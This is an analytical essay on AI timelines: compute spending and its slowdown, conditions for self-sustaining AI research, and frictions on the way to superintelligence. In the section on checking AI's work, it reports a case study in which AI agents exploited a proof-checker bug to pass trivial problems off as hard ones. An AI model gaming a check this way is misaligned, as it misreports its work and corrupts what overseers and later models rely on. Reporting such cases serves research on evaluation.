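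OpenAI's spending plans have also changed since the forecast. In February 2026, the company told investors that it would spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030, which it presented as a reduction from earlier plans (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). In July, the figure reportedly rose to $750 billion (Hess, 2026, *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*), and a company presentation from the same month gave $856 billion. Stan cautions that the last figure includes infrastructure, so the figures may not cover the same things.

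If the whole 43% increase were real and went into research compute, it would bring milestones forward by about three months while compute was growing fourfold a year, and by about a year after growth slowed to 1.4-fold a year. In practice, OpenAI would use much of the extra compute to serve customers.

The plan may also be hard to finance. According to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026), OpenAI forecasts total revenue of $840 billion through 2030, slightly less than it plans to spend on compute and infrastructure. It expects annual revenue to rise from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, or about 1.8-fold a year. If spending on compute grew at that rate and a dollar bought 1.4 times as much compute each year, OpenAI's compute would grow about 2.5-fold a year.

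That slowdown would be much gentler than the one in the example. The slope on a log plot would fall by only a third, so each year between the start of the slowdown and a milestone's original forecast date would add about six months to the wait instead of three years. How sharply compute growth slows can therefore matter more than exactly when it does.

### This decade or much later

Some forecasters argue that the coming slowdown supports short timelines. In an addendum to Situational Awareness' *From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner writes that he used to doubt forecasts that put much of the probability of AGI in this decade, because they seemed to assume that people alive now were special. He changed his mind when he decided that forecasters should be uncertain about how many orders of magnitude of effective compute AGI needs, rather than how many years it will take. Moore's law at its fastest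 delivered 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude a decade. He expects more than ten in the 2020s, and far slower progress once the one-time gains run out.

Suppose AGI needs between 0 and 12 more orders of magnitude of effective compute, with every amount in that range equally likely. Suppose also that effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year for four years, then by a quarter of an order of magnitude a year.

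| Years from now | Chance that AGI has arrived, with the slowdown | Chance without a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33% | 33% |
| 8 | 42% | 67% |
| 12 | 50% | 100% |
| 20 | 67% | 100% |

The chance of AGI is about 8% in each of the first four years and 2% in each later year. Each of the first four years is therefore more likely than any later year to be the one in which AGI arrives, though the chance that it arrives within 12 years is only about even. This is why Aschenbrenner can say that people may reasonably disagree about the median date while insisting that the single most likely year falls around the end of this decade.

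His argument works only if effective compute is the right measure of what AGI needs. If AGI depends instead on an insight researchers could have at any time, it is more likely to arrive during the years of fast compute growth only because more people are working on the problem with more money.

In the LessWrong post *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov (2025) calculates how long the slow period could last by comparing the largest training systems that companies have built or could build.

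| Year | Training system | Operations per second | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 24,000 A100 chips | 7 × 10¹⁸ | |
| 2024 | About 100,000 H100 chips | 10²⁰ | $4 billion to $5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips | 1.1 × 10²¹ | $22 billion to $28 billion |
| 2028, if the trend continues | | 1.5 × 10²² | $140 billion |
| 2030, if the trend continues | | | $770 billion |

In this series, computing power grows about 3.55-fold a year and cost about 2.35-fold, so the systems of 2028 would be about 2,000 times as powerful as those of 2022. Nesov thinks spending $140 billion is just about possible, but that nobody will spend $770 billion unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. If spending stops growing after 2028, computing power will grow only as chips improve, by about 1.4-fold a year. At that rate, another 2,000-fold increase would take until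 about 2050, more than 20 years instead of six.

In the comments, Nesov and a reader agreed on a slightly faster rate of about 1.55-fold a year, which would complete the second 2,000-fold increase in about 2045. The reader assumed that chip production grows 1.3-fold a year and chip performance 1.2-fold. Nesov started from spending and allowed for the largest AI companies to grow richer as AI spreads through the economy. Another reader asked whether chips would keep improving, because chipmakers would have less money for research if their sales stopped growing.

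Nesov argues that the second 2,000-fold increase might also add less capability than the first, because human text would have run out by then. Many of the newest models save compute by using only a small part of their parameters for each token, but the sparsest designs he considers need about six times as much text for each parameter in use. He estimates that one trained on the 2028 system would need about 1,400 trillion tokens, several times the usable supply.

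Nesov doesn't particularly expect this outcome. He assumes that no new breakthrough arrives and that reinforcement learning doesn't create broad new abilities. Whether it would was an open question when he wrote. Since then, reinforcement learning has taken AI much further in fields where answers can be checked. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an essay by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that by its October 2026 update AI had solved six of the 50 unsolved mathematics problems in an Epoch AI collection.

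80,000 Hours similarly concludes that either AI will be able to sustain its own progress by 2028–2032 or the chance of reaching AGI in any given year will fall sharply. It expects growth in AI compute to slow from threefold a year to about 1.5-fold after 2028, as chip factories reach their limits. Two years of progress at the earlier pace would then take three to five years, and slower growth in the number of researchers could stretch that to five to seven. The proportionality result gives about 5.4 years for the compute slowdown alone, slightly more than the three-to-five-year estimate.

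### One compute curve, different thresholds

Forecasters who expect very different dates for powerful AI often agree that compute growth will slow. According to 80,000 Hours, even the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for short timelines, projects a gradual slowdown.

| Forecaster | When compute growth slows | What they expect from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | After the early 2030s | AI able to do an AI researcher's job, plausibly by 2027 |
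| AI Futures Project | Gradually | An automated coder around 2027 to 2030, and AI better than experts at nearly all cognitive work one to three years later |
| 80,000 Hours | After 2028 | Transformative AI within a few years (40%) or later but before 2036 (30%) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | About 2028 | Month-long tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, if AI doesn't speed up research |
| Nesov | Between 2027 and 2029 | Possibly decades more if no breakthrough comes first |

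The differences in the right-hand column come mostly from where each forecaster puts the threshold. In the example where AGI needs between 0 and 12 more orders of magnitude, a sceptic might rule out anything below 6 and keep the rest of the range. With the same compute curve, the sceptic then gives AGI no chance of arriving before the slowdown, and the date by which it has an even chance of arriving moves from 12 years away to 24.

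The slowdown therefore makes a forecast more sensitive to its threshold. One more order of magnitude takes one year before the slowdown and four years after it. The AI Futures Project gives the same reason for the long tail of late dates in its forecast, in which growth in compute and human labour slows over time.

Assumptions about difficulty can move forecast dates just as far. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) compares an 8-parameter model with the AI Futures Project's 33-parameter model. One parameter in the larger model sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, and changing it could move the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

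No one has measured what time horizon would be enough to automate AI research. The LessWrong post that forecast month-long tasks by 2027 or 2029 puts its median date for automating it at the end of 2028, but its author thinks that completing year-long tasks half the time would very likely not be enough. In the earlier example, reaching even that level takes 14 years with a slowdown and a seven-month doubling time, or about five and a half years if horizons double every four months until the slowdown. The author's date is earlier because the forecast assumes further breakthroughs and assumes that AI will speed up research before it can do all of it.

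## Whether AI systems doing AI research could outrun the limits

Whitfill and colleagues' delays apply only if AI systems don't start speeding up AI research. If they do, each model could help design a better one, and faster algorithmic progress could make up for slower growth in computing power. This is the most serious reply to the saturation objection, because such progress could continue after the supply of chips and money stopped growing. AI capabilities would still level off eventually, but they might grow faster first and reach a much higher level.

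### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Better AI supplies more research labour, but each improvement also uses up an idea and leaves harder ones to find. Let S be all the research effort spent so far and A the algorithmic efficiency it has produced. If each doubling of S brings r doublings of A, then

A = S^r

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so the research done each month is proportional to A. The time needed to double S is then proportional to

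S / A = S^(1 − r)

The parameter r is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles for each doubling of research input. If r is below 1, each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the last. If r is exactly 1, progress is a steady exponential. If r is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last, and the acceleration sustains itself with no new chips or people.

Published estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists several, including 0.83 for computer chess and 1.89 for language models. Tadepalli's own estimate is 1.07. The table shows how long successive doublings of S take at each value if the first takes a year.

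| Doubling of total research | r = 0.83 | r = 1.07 | r = 1.89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 13.5 months | 11.4 months | 6.5 months |
| Third | 15.2 months | 10.9 months | 3.5 months |
| Fifth | 19.2 months | 9.9 months | 1 month |
| Tenth | 34.7 months | 7.8 months | 1.4 days |

With r at 0.83, progress slows even though AI does all the work. With r at 1.89, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in 26 months. That is impossible in a finite world, so returns must fall or another limit must stop the acceleration before then. With r at 1.07, progress accelerates so slightly that the infinite series takes 21 years, and for the first few years a forecaster could hardly distinguish it from an ordinary exponential. Crossing the threshold therefore doesn't guarantee superintelligence soon.

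### How strong the feedback is now

AI systems don't yet do all the research, so the present strength of the feedback depends on how much they help the people who do it. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, split the loop into three links. Progress accelerates by itself if

(return to research) × (gain in research effort from more capable AI) × (gain in capability from better algorithms) > 1

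They set the first link at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. For the third, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises by around 6.5 points when effective compute is multiplied by e (about 2.7). To reach the threshold, the middle link must exceed 1/6.5, so each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have been at the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

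Cunningham and colleagues put the actual figure at about 9%. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Meeting the threshold over the same 16 points would have taken roughly a tenfold gain.

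They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Spread over the same 16 points, those gains would be 2% to 4% a point, so the feedback would have to be about four to seven times stronger to sustain itself. That is close to Naam's estimate of 5 to 10 times.

An average can also hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come during the last 8 of the 16 points, the return over those 8 would have been about 17% a point, just above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback is strengthening and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future, so their calculation, which covers the past two years, is weaker evidence about the next two.

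More capable AI also earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the strengths of these spending loops add to that of the research loop. At 9% a point, the research loop has about 0.6 of the strength it needs, so the spending loops would have to supply the other 0.4. Cunningham and colleagues expect the spending loops to work more slowly. These loops also depend on chip factories and power stations, so they face the limits on spending and construction that the research loop might avoid.

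Crossing the threshold might bring only a temporary spurt. Suppose training a model involves two processes, each using half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer needed any compute, total efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where people can easily check an improvement, such as making a model run faster, and less with new network designs. Some of the easily checked improvements also have little room to grow. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

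### What the laboratories report about themselves

Most of the direct evidence comes from the companies that are trying to automate their own research. Cunningham and colleagues collect these figures:

| Company | What it measured | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Staff members' own estimates of how much Claude speeds up their work | About 4 times |
| Anthropic | Lines of code merged per engineer per day, 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | Up about 8 times |
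| Anthropic | How often Claude made better research decisions than human researchers | 64% in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025 |
| OpenAI | Share of research compute spent on running AI for internal coding, over the six months to July 2026 | Up 100-fold |

These figures are self-reported, and none of them measures how much faster algorithms improve. An engineer can merge eight times as much code without making eight times as much progress. OpenAI's figure describes how it uses its chips, and a share that grew 100-fold must have started at 1% or less. People also misjudge their own speed-up, and the companies have a commercial interest in showing that their products work.

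Still, the figures agree in direction, and METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before partly supports them. If the estimate holds up, the acceleration is real but much smaller than fourfold or eightfold, and the estimate doesn't show how much of it came from AI doing research rather than from extra chips or staff.

Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish what they spend on staff, experiments and AI researchers, and to run randomised trials of how much a more capable model helps. Without such data, even a well-built forecasting model relies on a guess about how much AI speeds up AI research.

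### More AI researchers or more capable ones

The simple condition treats research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research institute GovAI, thinks this is implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

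Tadepalli separates efficiency, the work AI does per unit of compute on tasks it can already perform, from capability, the share of research tasks it can perform. A software intelligence explosion, meaning self-sustaining acceleration with a fixed number of chips and people, requires both to improve fast enough.

If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress. Under his baseline assumption about how well tasks substitute for one another, unlimited AI labour raises total research effort at most about sixfold when AI can do half the tasks, and at most about 370-fold when it can do 90%. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of work, but the same chips have to cover all of it, so the number of AI researchers doesn't grow.

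He estimates capability from METR's time horizons and calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people. This gives a return of 3.45, well above the threshold of 1, but the 95% range is 0.60 to 8.22. For efficiency, he compares growth of about 2.5-fold a year with growth in research staff of about 2.4-fold, which gives a return of 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52.

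Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from the ranges that published evidence supports. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of them. He warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the draws. Knowing how fast efficiency is growing would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than knowing all the other inputs together. An explosion occurred in 85% of the draws with the fastest fifth of efficiency growth and in none of those with the slowest fifth. Published estimates of efficiency growth still differ too widely to show which case is real.

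The capability estimate may be too high for research work. Most of METR's tasks have checkable answers, and in its November tests AI did worse where success depended on judgment. If research contains many such tasks, capability could be the bottleneck after all. On the other hand, in Tadepalli's model AI never takes over research completely, and research judgment better than any human's counts only as extra efficiency. The model also leaves out the compute that experiments need.

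### Whether experiments would run short of compute

Millions of AI researchers would have little to do if they had to wait for chips to test their ideas. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note that the organisation calls rough, expresses this objection with an equation from economics:

Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the speed of algorithmic progress, K the compute for experiments and L the research labour, all set to 1 today. ρ describes how well labour can replace compute. If ρ is negative, Y can't exceed 2^(−1/ρ) while compute stays fixed, however many AI researchers there are and however clever they become.

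| ρ | Fastest possible progress, compared with today |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2× |
| −0.4 | 6× |
| −0.2 | 32× |
| −0.1 | 1,024× |
| 0 | No limit |

Epoch AI made the objection using a value of −0.4 from a study of American manufacturing, and concluded that an intelligence explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. Ideas also get harder to find, so progress would slow after reaching its maximum speed.

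Forethought thinks estimates from manufacturing are a poor guide. The studies behind them mostly cover cases in which the ratio of labour to capital changed about twofold, but an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster. Researchers have ways to save resources that factories lack, such as testing ideas at a smaller scale or stopping unpromising runs early. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can also run twice as many experiments.

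Sceptics answer that only experiments close to full size matter, and that efficiency gains don't increase their number. Forethought replies that such experiments have already become scarcer, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of compute, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed.

That reply is weaker if Gundlach and colleagues are right that much of the measured progress came from larger training runs. Past progress would then say little about what happens when the size of those runs stops growing. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case in which capability is

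C = min(A, T) × T

where T is training compute. Once algorithms (A) have outrun T, better ones add nothing until T grows. They also give a possible way out. Developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were scaling up, and they might find different ones if compute stopped growing.

Forethought's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, which would let an intelligence explosion run for some time before compute limited it. It treats differences within that range as minor while research labour is up to 1,000 times today's level, but by its own formula, a thousandfold increase in labour speeds up progress 32-fold if ρ is 0 and only about 10-fold if ρ is −0.2. Forethought gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective compute could rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware, despite the compute bottleneck.

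That estimate rests largely on conversations with AI researchers about what abundant labour could do. Direct evidence is scarce. The main attempt to measure how well labour substitutes for compute in AI research was inconclusive, according to Cunningham and colleagues. An experiment that gave research teams different amounts of labour and compute would help, but it would be expensive.

### Frictions on the way to superintelligence

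Even an accelerating loop has to slow down at some point, though Genewein and colleagues call that point unknown. An S-curve that levels off far above human ability would still pass through superintelligence. Premise 5 of the objection therefore needs a reason to think the ceiling is lower. The Google DeepMind report lists seven frictions and, for each, something that might overcome it.

| Friction | How it could hold AI back | What might overcome it |
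|---|---|---|
| Data | Developers run out of good text | Simulations, practice and self-play |
| Resources | Money, chips or energy can't keep growing | Revenue from AI and more efficient methods |
| Methods | Large neural networks can't reach human-level generality | New methods, which AI may help to find |
| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort than the last | Large numbers of AI researchers |
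| Human concepts | AI trained on human ideas can't form new ones | Learning from direct experience, or large groups of AI systems |
| Evaluation | People can't reliably score work better than their own | Tests that AI helps to build, and open-ended goals such as scientific progress |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents or public opposition lead to limits | Competition between companies and countries |

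Several of these frictions, such as research getting harder, would slow progress without determining where it stops. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up Moore's law takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years, but if effective compute grows tenfold a year, a developer could run 18 times as many AI researchers at the same cost after about 15 months. If investment stopped growing and effective compute grew 4.5-fold a year, it would take just under two years. These times cover only the thinking part of research, since AI researchers would still have to run experiments.

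Deliberate slowdown is also more likely to delay AI than to cap it. According to Cunningham and colleagues, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Opposition on that scale can slow the growth of compute, but it would cap AI only if the governments of all countries able to build advanced AI kept strict limits in place for a long time.

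### Reasons to expect a ceiling near human ability

It would be a coincidence for AI to stop near human level unless something connected the limit to humans. Training data provides such a connection, and Hartmann's expected limit, a very intelligent human who remembers everything, depends on it.

Genewein and colleagues call the problem the abstraction barrier. They imagine training a modern model on the same amount of text, but limited to scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model would arrive at general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as universal gravitation and calculus. If they are right, today's models may owe their superhuman results to speed and memory, and progress may slow once they have mastered what people already know.

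The thought experiment is persuasive about how far a model could get by rearranging old text, but less so as a comparison with people, since no one person could have got from pre-Newtonian science to general relativity either. That took a society centuries of observation and experiment. A fairer test would let the AI observe and experiment too, which is the remedy Genewein and colleagues suggest.

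AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess, shogi and Go, and became better than any human at all three by learning from its own play. An earlier version, AlphaGo Zero, learned Go without human games and won 100 games to none against the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. People had studied Go for thousands of years, but human skill was still far from a ceiling.

But a game has fixed rules, a perfect simulator and a clear winner, and much of what people want from superintelligence has none of these. Mathematics is in between, because computers can check many proofs. Genewein and colleagues note that OpenAI has generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch, many with computer-checkable proofs. These results are evidence against the view that AI is strictly limited to what people already know. They don't refute the abstraction barrier, which concerns new concepts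 more than new results.

### Limits on checking AI's work

Self-play improves a system only if something reliably separates better moves from worse ones. Outside games, people often have to judge, and they can't easily grade work that is better than their own. If the grading is flawed, an AI system may learn to exploit the flaw and raise its score without becoming more capable.

Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one. Other agents picked up the trick and used it on unsolved problems. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott, but had no power to stop the cheating. An AI system that used such results to train its successor would be training it on errors.

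Reliance on human judges is the most plausible reason to expect slower progress around human level, because that is where their judgment begins to fail. It doesn't set a firm ceiling, since checking an answer is often easier than finding it, and contests between AI systems can show which is stronger without a human judge. Even so, progress might continue quickly in programming and mathematics while stalling in work that is hard to check. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration and think it more likely in the near term than a broad one. It could produce systems that far exceed any human in some fields but still fall short of superintelligence, which requires superiority in nearly all fields.

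### Real-world experiments and unpredictability

Some knowledge comes only from the physical world, and more computing can't speed up physical processes. An AI studying biology would have to wait for cells to grow, just as a human biologist does. Genewein and colleagues suggest that this could limit the growth of intelligence to the pace of experimental science. If so, a feedback loop that involves laboratories and chip factories would take years, while one that involves only software might take months.

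Slow experiments delay human researchers too, and AI might need fewer experiments if it chose them better. Slow experiments are therefore a strong argument against superintelligence arriving within a few years, but a weak argument against it ever arriving.

Hartmann's point that no intelligence could forecast far ahead has a similar weakness. Genewein and colleagues include such limits, along with the speed of light and the limits of logic, among the reasons superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. But superintelligence only has to outperform people. A limit that applies to every forecaster narrows the gap between the best possible forecaster and the best human one, and may close it in some fields. It doesn't explain why AI would fail to pass people in fields where there is still room to improve.

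### Many copies of a human-level system

Even if individual AI systems levelled off at about human ability, Genewein and colleagues' route to superintelligence through millions of copies might still work, because the copies could share what they learn and coordinate more closely than any human organisation.

This argument assumes that numbers can make up for quality, which Tadepalli rejects for research. A million copies of a mediocre researcher might all miss the same idea. Genewein and colleagues partly share this concern. They attribute the success of human groups to parallel work and to diversity among specialists, and say that today's groups of AI agents often gain only from the parallel work. They write that it is an open question whether copies of one model can become more capable together than separately. Large groups would have the clearest advantage on problems that divide into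 many parts, such as searching for software bugs or testing thousands of possible drugs.

The answer also depends on how a forecaster defines superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues' strict definition requires AI to outperform a large organisation of experts. They place a system that only matches human experts across a broad range of tasks between AGI and superintelligence. If AI levelled off above every individual expert but below such an organisation, it would fall short of superintelligence on their definition, but it could still qualify if superintelligence meant AI far better than the best individual humans.
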